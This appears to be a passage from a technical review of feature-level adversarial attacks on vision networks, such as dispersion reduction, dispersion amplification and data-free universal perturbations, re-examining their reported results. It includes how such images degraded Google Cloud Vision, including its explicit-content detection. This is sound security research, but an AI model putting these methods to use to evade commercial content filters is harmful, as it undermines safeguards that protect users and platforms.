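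The size of the backbone effect depends on the attack, however. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to recognise manipulated faces, varying the backbone, the pretraining and the training data separately. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, sharing the exact backbone raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points, more than any other shared property. Under a second attack, which optimised over randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the image, sharing pretraining and training data raised it most, by about 21 and 19 points respectively.

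YOLOv3 was harder to disrupt than the other detectors, even when clean scores were equal. On ImageNet, where every clean score is 100, DR left it with an average of 19.7, compared with 2.3 to 6.1 for the other four detectors. The output-loss attacks were also less effective against it. DR's disadvantage against TI-DIM on this detector comes entirely from the VOC images, where DR left an average of 42.4 and TI-DIM 37.4. On COCO, DR was slightly ahead, at 22.2 against 23.0. Lu and colleagues don't explain this difference between the datasets, and the detector's backbone can't account for it.

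Image size complicates the comparison between surrogates. The altered images were 224 by 224 pixels for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 but 299 by 299 for Inception-v3. Detectors tend to miss small objects in small images, so Inception-v3's apparent weakness may come partly from its larger images. Image size probably doesn't explain all of it, because Inception-v3 was also the weakest surrogate on ImageNet, where the scoring takes into account what each detector found in the clean image.

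### The margin with equal numbers of steps

The headline result is that DR reduced detection to an average mAP of 12.8, against 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best of the baselines. The 12.8 is an average over 30 scores, all at 100 steps. The 16.7 is an average over 60, because it pools TI-DIM's runs at 20 steps with those at 100. Adding up the printed scores gives

$$\frac{561.4 + 441.3}{60} = 16.7 \quad \text{for TI-DIM at 20 and 100 steps together,}$$

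$$\frac{441.3}{30} = 14.7 \quad \text{for TI-DIM at 100 steps,} \qquad \frac{382.9}{30} = 12.8 \quad \text{for DR at 100 steps.}$$

With equal steps, the gap is therefore 1.9 points rather than 3.9. The same pooling affects every average in the paper and its supplement, and separating the runs cuts each gap by roughly half. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Test | DR | Best baseline, both settings pooled | Gap | Best baseline at 100 steps | Gap |
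|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, COCO and VOC | 12.8 | 16.7 (TI-DIM) | 3.9 | 14.7 (TI-DIM) | 1.9 |
| Segmentation, COCO and VOC | 20.0 | 25.9 (DIM) | 5.9 | 23.3 (DIM) | 3.3 |
| Detection, ImageNet | 7.4 | 11.2 (TI-DIM) | 3.8 | 9.5 (DIM) | 2.1 |
| Segmentation, ImageNet | 16.9 | 21.7 (TI-DIM) | 4.8 | 19.3 (DIM) | 2.3 |

Lu and colleagues also write that mAP was 52% lower and mIoU 31% lower under DR than under the best baseline. Their pooled averages for COCO and VOC give reductions of about 24% and 23%, by the usual definition of a percentage reduction. When the attacks run for the same number of steps, the reductions are 13% and 14%.

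The win counts need no such correction, because DR had to beat both the 20-step and the 100-step baselines to win a case. It did so in 25 of the 30 detection cases. The correction does change the size of DR's advantage, which is modest on average and varies a lot by target. It is 5.3 points on SSD, around 2 on Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and negative on YOLOv3.

The number of steps matters so much here because the overfitting described earlier for transfer between classifiers did not appear. Lu and colleagues ran all the attacks for 20, 100 and 500 steps against four detectors and found no sign that longer runs transferred worse. Going from 20 to 100 steps made the output-loss attacks much stronger, lowering average mAP on COCO and VOC from 31.5 to 20.7 under PGD and from 18.7 to 14.7 under TI-DIM.

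Later work on evaluation supports separating the two settings. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that the best step count and step size differ between attacks, and that transfer is more sensitive to such settings than researchers had assumed. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate attacks on networks they cannot inspect, recommends running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing attacks given equal computation rather than equal steps. By that standard, even the 100-step comparison is slightly unfair to DR, whose steps take less computation.

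In the supplement, Lu and colleagues compared the methods on YOLOv3 and DeepLabv3 using COCO images. Every attack used $\varepsilon = 8$, half the usual budget, and 20 steps of size 1. DR was best in five of the six comparisons, by between 3.2 and 6.0 points. The exception was YOLOv3 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where PGD reduced mAP to 40.1 and DR reduced it to 41.1. DR did well on YOLOv3 with the other two surrogates, so it isn't always weak on this detector.

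DR's lead is clear here but much smaller at 100 steps, and scores elsewhere in the supplement suggest a reason. They are for ordinary DR after 20 steps of size 1, apparently with the full budget of 16, and cover four of the five detectors on COCO. The matching baseline runs are in the main paper.

| Average mAP on four detectors, COCO | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 14.6 | 11.4 |
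| DR | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| Gap | 3.7 | 1.7 |

DR gets most of its effect within the first 20 steps, while TI-DIM is still improving. DR is therefore more efficient as well as somewhat stronger, but its lead shrinks with more steps. Lu and colleagues state that DR after 20 steps beats the baselines after 500. Their supplement does not support this in every case. With VGG-16 as the source model, DR after 20 steps left RetinaNet with an mAP of 5.9 on COCO, and MI-FGSM after 100 steps left it with 5.8. The gap was larger on YOLOv3, where the scores were 21.2 and 19.0.

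### Which layer to attack

Unlike output-loss attacks, DR requires the attacker to choose a layer. Jia and colleagues compared a shallow, a middle and a deep layer in each of two surrogates, using 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They measured the accuracy of two classifiers and the mAP of two detectors under attack.

| Surrogate and layer | Inception-v3, accuracy | DenseNet, accuracy | RetinaNet, mAP | YOLOv3, mAP |
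|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, shallow (conv1.2) | 52.5% | 29.3% | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, middle (conv3.3) | 28.7% | 34.6% | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| VGG-16, deep (conv5.1) | 35.5% | 44.8% | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, shallow (conv1) | 53.7% | 63.1% | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152, middle (conv3.8.3) | 25.8% | 34.7% | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, deep (conv5.3.3) | 28.4% | 41.5% | 20.5 | 38.5 |

They conclude that middle layers transfer best, which is true in five of the eight comparisons. The evidence is stronger for VGG-16 than for ResNet-152, whose deep layer was the best choice against both detectors. Attacking that layer reduced RetinaNet's mAP to 20.5, compared with 29.5 for the middle layer. The later tests still attacked ResNet-152's middle layer, so they may understate how well DR works with that surrogate. This table also has the original papers' only results for DR against publicly available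 classifiers. It includes no other attack, so it cannot show whether DR beats an output-loss attack when the surrogate and the target perform the same task.

Lu and colleagues then ran a finer sweep through 11 layers of VGG-16, from conv2.1 to conv5.3, on VOC images. Attacks on the middle layers again caused the largest drops in detection and segmentation scores, and they also reduced the standard deviation the most. They argue that the pixel budget limits how far the standard deviation can fall in early layers, and that in layers near the output it is already too small to fall much further.

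They suggest using this pattern to pick a layer by running the attack on several layers of the surrogate and choosing the one with the largest fall in standard deviation. This rule is useful because it needs no access to the target. But it compares absolute falls, and layers differ in the natural scale of their activations. A fall from 2 to 1.5 is larger than one from 0.4 to 0.1, although the second removes 75% of the dispersion and the first only 25%. The sweep covers a single network, so it is unclear whether the rule holds for others, and ResNet-152's results against the two detectors give some reason to doubt it.

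The sweep also used three targets from the main tests (YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DeepLabv3) and images from one of the same collections. Choosing a setting on the networks used for the final comparison can inflate a method's results, and the baselines had no equivalent tuning. The effect is probably small for VGG-16, because Jia and colleagues had already chosen conv3.3 using ImageNet photographs.

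### Attacking part of the map, or several surrogates

As the previous section described, evening out only the highest 20% of activations made DR far weaker when VGG-16 was the surrogate. The same happened with ResNet-152, where Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO was 17.6 under this partial attack and 3.1 under the full one. With Inception-v3, Lu and colleagues found a much smaller loss. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 16.4 under the partial attack and 10.5 under the full one, and the segmentation networks' mIoU scores hardly differed, at 26.7 against 25.8 for DeepLabv3 and 19.6 against 18.7 for FCN. How much the lower 80% of activations contribute therefore depends on the surrogate or on the layer chosen in it.

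Combining surrogates barely helped. Lu and colleagues made adversarial images using all three classifiers together and compared them with images from the best single surrogate for each of six targets on COCO. The combination was better on three targets and worse on three, and no difference exceeded 0.6 points. YOLOv3's score fell to 19.2 with the combination and to 19.8 with VGG-16 alone. They advise against the combination because it takes much more computation for so little gain.

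This may be because VGG-16 supplied most of the useful gradient and the other two surrogates neither helped nor hurt much. That seems more likely than the surrogates' middle layers being so alike that a second and third add nothing new, as the idea of shared features would predict. If the layers were that alike, Inception-v3 should have been nearly as good a surrogate as VGG-16, but attacks made with it left Faster R-CNN with roughly four times as much mAP.

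### The test on Google Cloud Vision

To test whether DR would work on a commercial system whose design is secret, Lu and colleagues tried their images on four functions of Google Cloud Vision: labelling images, locating objects, recognising explicit content, and finding and reading text. They used only 100 images per task because Google charges for each query. For labels, objects and text, they counted the service's output on the clean image as correct, so the clean score is again 100. For explicit content, the score is the share of pornographic images that the service still rated as likely or very likely to be adult.

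| Task and score | DR from VGG-16 | DIM from VGG-16 | MI-FGSM from VGG-16 | DR from ResNet-152 | DIM from ResNet-152 | MI-FGSM from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, accuracy | 23% | 39% | 41% | 25% | 49% | 37% |
| Objects, mAP | 32.9 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| Explicit content, accuracy | 35% | 57% | 62% | 31% | 60% | 61% |
| Text location, average precision | 20.9 | 29.9 | 38.2 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 40.4 |
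| Words read correctly | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

DR did the most damage in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was text location with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, where DIM was ahead by 0.4 points. A single image classifier, used as the surrogate, produced images that disrupted four different tasks in a system with unknown networks and training data. The output-loss attacks did this too, though less well. MI-FGSM with VGG-16 as the surrogate cut label accuracy from 100% to 41%, so most of the drop under DR did not depend on its objective.

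With only 100 images, some of the differences could be due to chance. If the results of two attacks are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for DR's 16-point lead over DIM on labels, with VGG-16 as the source model, is about 3 to 29 points. With ResNet-152 as the source model, the interval for DR's 12-point lead over MI-FGSM is about −1 to 25 points, which includes zero. The leads on explicit content, 22 and 29 points, are too large to attribute to chance. These intervals are rough because the attacks used the same images, and comparing the results image by image would be more precise.

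The larger problem is that the attacks differed in more than their objective. DR used the Adam optimiser, while MI-FGSM and DIM took signed steps. DIM ran for the usual 20 steps, but Lu and colleagues do not say how many DR took in this test. Some of DR's lead may therefore come from a better optimiser or a longer run, much as unequal step counts inflated the averages for detection. They also left out TI-DIM, the strongest baseline on the public detectors. They did not test random noise of the same strength either, so it is unclear how much of the damage, particularly to small text, any disturbance of the pixels would have caused.

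The scores are for an older version of the service, because Google has since replaced the models behind all four functions. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* list new models for explicit content and labels in both 2020 and 2024, for text in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and for object location in 2023. The test is also older than the conference paper, since Jia and colleagues had already published the same scores in May 2019.

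More recent tests of commercial services have used output-based attacks with the harder aim of making the service return a particular wrong label. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tried this on Google Cloud Vision, also with 100 images, and found it much harder to fool than the usual research models. *S4ST* (2024) had more success across services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, using 100 images and five target labels. With a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the chosen label or a close equivalent appeared in the output 69.6% of the time on average, and this rose to 91.7% with several surrogates. When *S4ST* submitted clean images to Baidu's service as a control, the chosen labels never appeared. Commercial services were still vulnerable to transferred images years after the DR test, but neither study included DR, so its effect on the newer models is unknown. Using several surrogates also helped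 *S4ST* much more than DR, which gained almost nothing from them on the public networks.

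## Dispersion amplification: raising the standard deviation instead

Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol (2021), in *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, attack a network by raising the standard deviation of one feature map. In most of their tests, this attack, dispersion amplification (DA), did more damage than DR, which suggests that too little contrast in the feature map doesn't fully explain why DR works. They started from DR and tried several other ways to distort a surrogate's early layers, including making one image's features resemble another's, and chose DA because it transferred best.

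Haleta and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, had in mind systems that combine several networks. They describe how Avito, an advertising platform, covered the number plates in its customers' car photographs with a watermark. A competitor copied the photographs and used a detector to find the watermark and replace it with its own, until Avito altered the images so that the detector failed. Avito, however, had only one network to fool. Haleta and colleagues limit their proposal to networks with general-purpose pretrained backbones, because earlier researchers had found that attacks transferred poorly in image forensics.

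### The loss and the factor η

Both attacks minimise a loss by gradient steps within the perturbation budget. With $x_0$ as the clean image, $x$ as the altered one and $f_k$ as the feature map of the chosen layer, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{DR}}(x) = \text{Std}(f_k(x)), \qquad L_{\text{DA}}(x) = \eta \cdot \text{Std}(f_k(x_0)) - \text{Std}(f_k(x)).$$

The factor $\eta$ is supposed to set how large an increase the attacker aims for. Haleta and colleagues used $\eta = 2$ throughout, so the loss reaches zero when the standard deviation has doubled.

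In the printed formula, however, $\eta$ has no effect on the attack. It multiplies the standard deviation of the clean image, which is constant, so the first term has no gradient. For the toy map (4, 1, 1, 0), whose standard deviation is 1.73, the loss starts at 1.73 if $\eta$ is 2 and at 3.46 if $\eta$ is 3, but the gradient is (−0.48, 0.10, 0.10, 0.29) in both cases. The attack also would not stop once the standard deviation had doubled, because the loss can go below zero.

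Yet Haleta and colleagues chose $\eta = 2$ because it gave the best results on a small subset of their data. Either the differences in results between values of $\eta$ were noise, or their code does something the formula omits. For example, $\eta$ would matter if the attack stopped as soon as the loss reached zero. It would also matter if the code squared the difference between the two terms, since the attack would then lower the standard deviation whenever it overshot the target.

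One step against this gradient changes the toy map to (4.48, 0.90, 0.90, −0.29) and raises its standard deviation to 2.07. If the layer ends in a ReLU, the last activation stays at zero and the standard deviation rises to 1.99. DA therefore has little room to lower weak activations in such a layer, so most of the increase has to come from raising strong ones. Only the pixel budget limits how far DA can raise the standard deviation, whereas DR cannot lower it below zero.

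### Which layer transfers best

To choose a layer, Haleta and colleagues ran DA on every convolutional layer of four classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-101, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2). Each classifier served in turn as the surrogate, with the others as targets. The researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet validation images, with a budget of 16/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This equals DR's budget of 16 for pixel values between 0 and 255.

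Attacking deeper layers tended to damage the surrogate more. Transfer to other networks rose with depth at first, peaked at the middle layers and then fell. Haleta and colleagues explain that deep features influence the prediction more but differ between architectures, while middle-layer features are complex enough to affect the prediction and general enough for other networks to share.

When DA targets deep layers, it damages the surrogate but transfers poorly, which points to deep features that are specific to one network. Lu and colleagues had suggested that DR works poorly near the output because the standard deviation there is already too small to fall much further. Lack of room can't be the whole problem, though, because DA has plenty of room to raise a small standard deviation and still transfers poorly.

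The middle peak was clear only for VGG-16. For the other three networks, the effect fluctuated from layer to layer. Haleta and colleagues suggest that skip connections make ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2 behave like collections of networks of different depths, and that Inception-v3 mixes features of several scales within each block. Both would blur the order from simple to complex features. However, their graph's caption assigns each panel to a target and each line within it to a surrogate. If that is correct, the smooth panel shows how VGG-16 responds as a target, but the explanation is about the surrogate's layers.

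They settled on a layer at about 0.45 of the network's depth. In VGG-16 that is the seventh layer (conv3.3, which DR used) if the count includes the three layers after the convolutions, and the sixth if it doesn't. At this depth, 100 iterations were enough for a reasonable success rate, and going beyond 500 was not worthwhile. Inception-v3 was the most resistant of the four networks.

### Results on detectors and segmentation networks

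Haleta and colleagues tested other tasks with COCO images, the 0.45 depth and 200 iterations. The targets included the detectors Fast R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3 and the segmentation network DeepLabv3. They report that DA beat DR in most cases, by amounts ranging from marginal to "pretty significant", with DeepLabv3 as an example of a large gap. They scored segmentation with mAP, so those scores are not comparable with the mIoU scores in the DR paper.

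The comparison between the two dispersion attacks is the more informative part of the study, since both use the same kind of objective and the same budget. But the depth of the attacked layer was chosen from a sweep with DA, and DR may work best at a different layer. All the classifiers in the sweep were convolutional, so the results are weak evidence about transformers. Layer normalisation applied directly to the attacked features would cancel a uniform increase in dispersion, just as it cancels a uniform reduction.

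DA and DR both beat the output-loss attacks in the study, but these were weak baselines: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, another name for I-FGSM) and L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. None of them uses momentum, random resizing or smoothed gradients. MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM, which do, had all appeared by 2019, and Haleta and colleagues cite the paper that introduced momentum.

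The DR experiments indicate how much this matters. In Lu and colleagues' detection tests at 100 steps, DR beat PGD, which closely resembles BIM, by about four times as much as it beat TI-DIM, the best baseline. DA usually beat DR, so it would probably have done well against TI-DIM too, but this inference is indirect because the networks and settings differed. It is weakest for YOLOv3, where TI-DIM beat DR.

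The baseline may also have been an unusual version of BIM. The printed formula moves every pixel by the full budget at each iteration, whereas BIM normally takes small steps. With a budget of 16, a pixel that starts at 120 could only take the values 104, 120 and 136. It is hard to tell whether this weakened the attack, because a single full-size step often transfers better than many small ones.

### Why raising the spread may be easier than lowering it

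Haleta and colleagues attribute DA's advantage to channels with opposite responses. In a layer about 40% of the way through MobileNetV2, they found that some channels were positively correlated and others negatively. DR pushes all activations toward one value, which they argue is hard when two channels move in opposite directions. DA only has to push such channels further apart, which preserves their correlation and, on their account, produces more distortion for the same pixel budget.

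Negative correlation does not by itself favour DA, though. Suppose one channel responds to an edge with activations of 2 and −2 at two positions, and another responds with −2 and 2. Halving the strength of the edge gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This halves the standard deviation but leaves the correlation at −1, so DR doesn't have to change the correlation either. Opposed channels do hinder DR when both are above the overall mean, because a pixel change that lowers one then raises the other, but they hinder DA just as much.

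A simpler explanation follows from the definition of the standard deviation. For any change $d$ to the activations $a$,

$$\text{Std}(a + d) + \text{Std}(a - d) \ge 2\,\text{Std}(a).$$

If a change lowers the standard deviation, the reverse change raises it by at least as much. Adding (−1, 1, 0, 0) to the toy map gives (3, 2, 1, 0) and lowers the standard deviation by 0.44, while subtracting it gives (5, 0, 1, 0) and raises the standard deviation by 0.65. If the layers up to the attacked one were linear, reversing a pixel change would reverse its effect on the activations, and DA could always move the standard deviation at least as far as DR, whatever the correlations between channels. Real layers are not linear and pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255, so this is only a tendency. It also does not show whether a larger change in the standard deviation causes more errors.

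### How the altered images look

The two attacks change a photograph in different ways. Haleta and colleagues describe DR's changes as larger patterns, mostly pale or grey patches that can resemble the artefacts of a poor camera. DA produces brighter colours and patterns that reminded them of DeepDream, a 2015 technique for showing what a network has learned. DeepDream changes an image to raise the activations of chosen units, which makes the patterns those units respond to appear in the picture. DA also tends to raise some activations a great deal, because it increases their spread within a layer, although it does not choose particular units.

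The paper compares the overall size of the changes using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure that rises as the average squared change in pixel values falls. Changing every pixel value by 16 gives a PSNR of 24 decibels, and changing only half of them gives 27. DR had a slightly higher PSNR than DA in all the experiments. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's opening summary that, for some tasks, DA is better in both perturbation size and effectiveness. Both attacks generally used the full budget, but the budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value, so the average change can still differ.

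### What it means that opposite changes both work

DA's success is hard to reconcile with the contrast analogy, and even harder to reconcile with the covariance argument. If a step that lowers dispersion reduces the correct class's logit, the opposite step must raise it. On the toy map, DA raises the logit of a class with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) from 4 to 4.48. Lu and colleagues' explanation of why DR causes errors therefore implies that DA should make the network more confident in the right answer.

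The two results can both hold, even in that simple model. When every deviation from the mean grows or shrinks by the same factor, the gap between two logits changes linearly with that factor, so only one direction can close it. But an image has many wrong classes, and one may gain from shrinkage while another gains from expansion. In the earlier example where DR strengthened the correct class, the weights were (1, 2, 2, 2) for the correct class and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the rival. If activations can be negative, doubling every deviation on the toy map changes their logits from 8 and 4 to 5.5 and 6.5, and the rival wins. One way to test this explanation would be to compare the wrong labels that each attack produces on the same photographs.

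Haleta and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that later layers have learned to handle ordinary feature maps and DA produces maps outside that range. DR would too, so any sufficiently large move away from ordinary activations might do harm. Consistent with this view, *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) found that in attacks on VGG-19 with small CIFAR-10 photographs, the fooling rate rose with the distance between the clean and altered features.

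Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, tested the effects of distance and direction separately. They ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, recorded the features and the loss along the way, and fitted a linear model that predicts the loss from the change in features. A second attack then pushed the features as far as possible in the direction the linear model associated with a higher loss. In one variant, the objective counted only the direction of the change. In two others, they fitted the linear model to results from adding random noise to the image or to the features, instead of results from I-FGSM. The table gives average success rates on ten other classifiers.

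| Attack | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM alone | 27.5% | 48.4% |
| Direction from I-FGSM, size counts | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| Direction from I-FGSM, size ignored | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Direction from noise in the image | 21.3% | 51.1% |
| Direction from noise in the features | 12.3% | 35.0% |

Size matters, since ignoring it cut the attack's success by more than half, but size alone is not enough. With a budget of 8, the attacks guided by noise moved the features by as much as 2,078 units on average, further than I-FGSM's 1,921, but fooled fewer networks. At 16, the budget used for DR and DA, a direction from noise in the image did slightly better than I-FGSM, though much worse than the informed direction. So at this budget it is roughly true that any large move does harm, but some moves do far more harm than others of similar size.

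Work on attention scores similarly shows that an attacker with access to the detector's gradients can succeed with several quite different disruptions, but has to aim for one of them. Jayasundara and colleagues flattened, reversed and shuffled the scores, and also tried moving the highest score to the region that previously had the lowest. Moving the highest score reduced the detector's mAP to 2.5, while random pixel noise with the same budget left it at 39.9, close to the clean score. On a second detector with a clean mAP of 56.8, the four changes reduced mAP to between 1.4 and 9.2, while noise left it at 56.2.

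Other feature attacks also differ in the direction they push activations. Ganeshan and colleagues' Feature Disruptive Attack suppresses high activations and boosts low ones, roughly the reverse of DA. On the toy map it would begin like DR, but nothing in its objective would stop it once the map was flat. *FSPGD* (2025), an attack on segmentation networks, is more like DA. It pushes features away from their clean values and also makes features at different positions less alike, on the grounds that near-identical features for separate objects of the same class weaken transfer.

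DR and DA may also harm a network in different ways. DR's grey patches suggest that it weakens patterns the network needs, and Lu and colleagues saw objects vanish from their detectors' output. DA's DeepDream-like patterns suggest that it adds strong evidence for things that are not in the picture. If so, DR should mainly cause detectors to miss objects, while DA should cause more false detections. Both kinds of error lower mAP, but separate counts of missed objects and false boxes could distinguish them.

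## Objectives built on the mean activation

An attacker can change how strongly a layer responds overall, rather than how widely its activations spread. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) raises the mean activation of every convolutional layer at once to create a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that fools a network when added to almost any image. It needs no images to compute this pattern, whereas an earlier method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs thousands of images similar to the network's training data, which an attacker rarely has.

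### The loss and the role of the product

Let $\delta$ be the pattern, and let $\bar l_i(\delta)$ be the mean activation of layer $i$, after the ReLU, when the network receives the pattern alone as its input. The attacker minimises

$$L(\delta) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar l_i(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_j| \le 10 \ \text{ for every pixel value } j.$$

Mopuri and Garg start from a random pattern, follow the gradient with Adam and clip the pattern to the budget after each step. Most pixel values soon reach the limit, where clipping undoes any further progress, so they halve every value in the pattern every 300 steps and continue. They use 1,000 held-out images to choose which version of the pattern to keep, but not to compute the gradient. They reason that spurious activity in one layer disrupts the features extracted by the next, and that the disturbance builds up until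 the network can no longer recognize what is in the image.

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's mean $m$ is $-1/m$. Layers with small means therefore get large weights. If two layers have means of 10 and 0.1, raising the first by 10% adds 1 to their sum, while raising the second by 10% adds only 0.01, so the second layer would have almost no effect on an attack that maximized the sum. With the logarithm of the product, either change lowers the loss by 0.095.

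Mopuri and Garg found that the product gave stronger patterns than the sum. They explain that the product forces the activations of all layers to rise, but this slightly overstates its effect. If two layers' means change from 10 and 0.1 to 30 and 0.05, the product rises even though the second mean halves. The loss does prevent a layer from being silenced completely, because it goes to infinity as any mean approaches zero. The logarithm doesn't change the direction of the gradient, since it only divides the product's gradient by the product. It keeps the numbers manageable, as 13 layers with a mean of 0.01 would have a product of $10^{-26}$.

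### How well the patterns transfer

In this line of work, the fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. Mopuri and Garg measured it on 50,000 ImageNet images with five classifiers that were already old or becoming outdated in 2017.

| Surrogate | Fooling rate on the surrogate | Average on the other four networks |
|---|---|---|
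| VGG-F | 81.6% | 41.3% |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 44.4% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 41.5% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 36.7% |

The patterns change an average of 41.3% of labels across all 20 pairs of different networks. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) later found, in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, that random patterns with the same budget change only 8% to 13%. Unlike I-FGSM perturbations, patterns made on the three deeper networks worked nearly as well on other networks as on their own surrogates. However, this gap is small partly because the attack was weak on those surrogates.

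Using images gives a stronger attack if they match the network's training data. With ImageNet photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method reached a fooling rate of 78.5% on GoogLeNet. With scene photographs from Places-205, it reached only 28.2%, half the rate of Fast Feature Fool. Mopuri and Garg also tested patterns made for ImageNet-trained networks on networks of the same design trained on Places-205. The fooling rate of Fast Feature Fool's patterns changed by 4.0 percentage points for VGG-16 and 6.1 for GoogLeNet, compared with 18.9 and 24.5 for the patterns made from images.

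### From the mean to the norm

In the 2018 version, GD-UAP, Mopuri and colleagues replaced each layer's mean with its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared activations. The norm combines the mean with dispersion:

$$\lVert a \rVert_2^2 = (n-1)\,\text{Std}(a)^2 + n\,\bar a^2.$$

For the toy map (4, 1, 1, 0), the mean and the standard deviation each contribute 9 to the squared norm of 18. Raising the norm therefore raises some mixture of the two, so GD-UAP is related to DA. The mean has the same gradient for every activation, while the norm's gradient is proportional to the activation, so it is four times as large for the 4 as for each 1.

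In a direct comparison that added real photographs to the pattern during the search, using the norm raised the fooling rate from 72.7% to 77.8% on VGG-16 but only from 65.4% to 66.7% on ResNet-152.

Fast Feature Fool gives the network inputs between −10 and 10 during the search, but in an attack the pattern has to work when added to an image whose values run from 0 to 255. Mopuri and colleagues therefore added random noise with the mean and range of real images to the pattern during the search, which made more difference than the previous change. The noise raised GD-UAP's fooling rate on VGG-16 from 45.5% to 63.1%, and its average transfer among the five networks in the table from 41.3% to 50.2%. Without the noise, GD-UAP was slightly weaker than Fast Feature Fool on both VGG networks.

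The features changed roughly as Mopuri and Garg had predicted. In VGG-16, the relative change in the features grew from layer to layer. At the input to the final layer, it was 0.87 for a pattern made without noise, 1.14 for one made with noise and 3.17 for one made with real photographs. The fooling rate rose in the same order.

Because the loss doesn't use labels, Mopuri and colleagues could run the attack unchanged on other kinds of networks. On the segmentation network FCN-8s, a pattern made using noise as input cut the mIoU from 65.5 to 39.1, while a random pattern cut it only to 64.3. They made the pattern on the same network they attacked, so the result isn't evidence that patterns transfer between tasks.

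### Later universal patterns

*TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a layer's values before the ReLU, when some are still negative. The attack raises the norm of the positive values and lowers that of the negative ones, so that values just below zero become positive and begin to affect later layers. It leaves out the deepest layers, on the grounds that shallow features are more alike across networks.

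Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, discuss how universal patterns lead a network to give most images the same wrong label. The pattern behaves rather like an image itself. Lee, Song and Son (2025) use this property in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*. DenseNet-121 classified one of their patterns as a safe, but classified parts of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. Their attack, PSP-UAP, cuts random pieces out of the unfinished pattern, enlarges them and uses them in place of the photographs that a data-free attack lacks. It also rotates, rescales or shuffles the pieces and gives more weight to those that the pattern does not yet disrupt. The objective is still the norm of the activations.

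The table gives averages of Lee and colleagues' scores for AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, all with a budget of 10. The SGA-UAP attack uses ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | Uses photographs | Fooling rate on the surrogate | Average on the other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM-UAP | No | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| PSP-UAP | No | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| SGA-UAP | Yes | 95.9% | 63.9% |

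SGA-UAP is stronger on the surrogate, while PSP-UAP is stronger on other networks except when the surrogate is GoogLeNet. PSP-UAP may transfer well because of its random transformations rather than its feature objective, since random transformations also help output-loss attacks transfer. Here, the transformations helped only when the attack had pieces with some content. They made both GD-UAP and TRM-UAP worse when applied to plain noise.

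These patterns have much less effect on a transformer. Lee and colleagues made one on DeiT3, a vision transformer, and it changed only 9.5% of DeiT3's own predictions. They suggest that the method suits convolutional networks because it was designed for them. The same pattern changed 43.1% of the predictions of the five older convolutional networks, so DeiT3 itself seems hard to disturb in this way, perhaps because layer normalisation partly undoes a general rise in activations. A pattern made on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, changed 86.6% of that network's predictions but only 13.9% of DeiT3's. A pattern made on ResNet-152 also had little effect on two networks trained to resist attacks, changing 19.8% and 13.1% of their predictions.

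Other researchers are still looking for better data-free objectives. In *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, Yan and Tian base theirs on an analysis of a network's linear and nonlinear layers.

### Splitting the channels at the mean

Raising every activation also strengthens the ones that identify the object. The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan and colleagues avoids this by treating strong and weak activations differently. It makes a separate perturbation for each image and uses the mean as a dividing line. At each position in a layer, the attacker computes the mean over all channels for the clean image and divides the channels into those above it and those below it. This division stays fixed while the image changes. The attacker then maximises

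$$\sum_i \Big( \log \lVert f_i(x')_{\text{below}} \rVert_2 - \log \lVert f_i(x')_{\text{above}} \rVert_2 \Big),$$

where the sum runs over the network's layers and each norm covers all positions in a layer. This suppresses the high activations, which Ganeshan and colleagues assume support the current prediction, though they admit that this is only an approximation.

The toy map (4, 1, 1, 0) represents four channels at one position. The mean is 1.5, so the first channel is above it and the other three are below. The objective is $\log\sqrt{2} - \log 4$, or −1.04, and its gradient is (−0.25, 0.50, 0.50, 0). One step along the gradient gives (3.75, 1.50, 1.50, 0). The fourth activation stays at 0 because each component of a norm's gradient is proportional to the corresponding activation, but it would start to rise once a pixel change made it positive.

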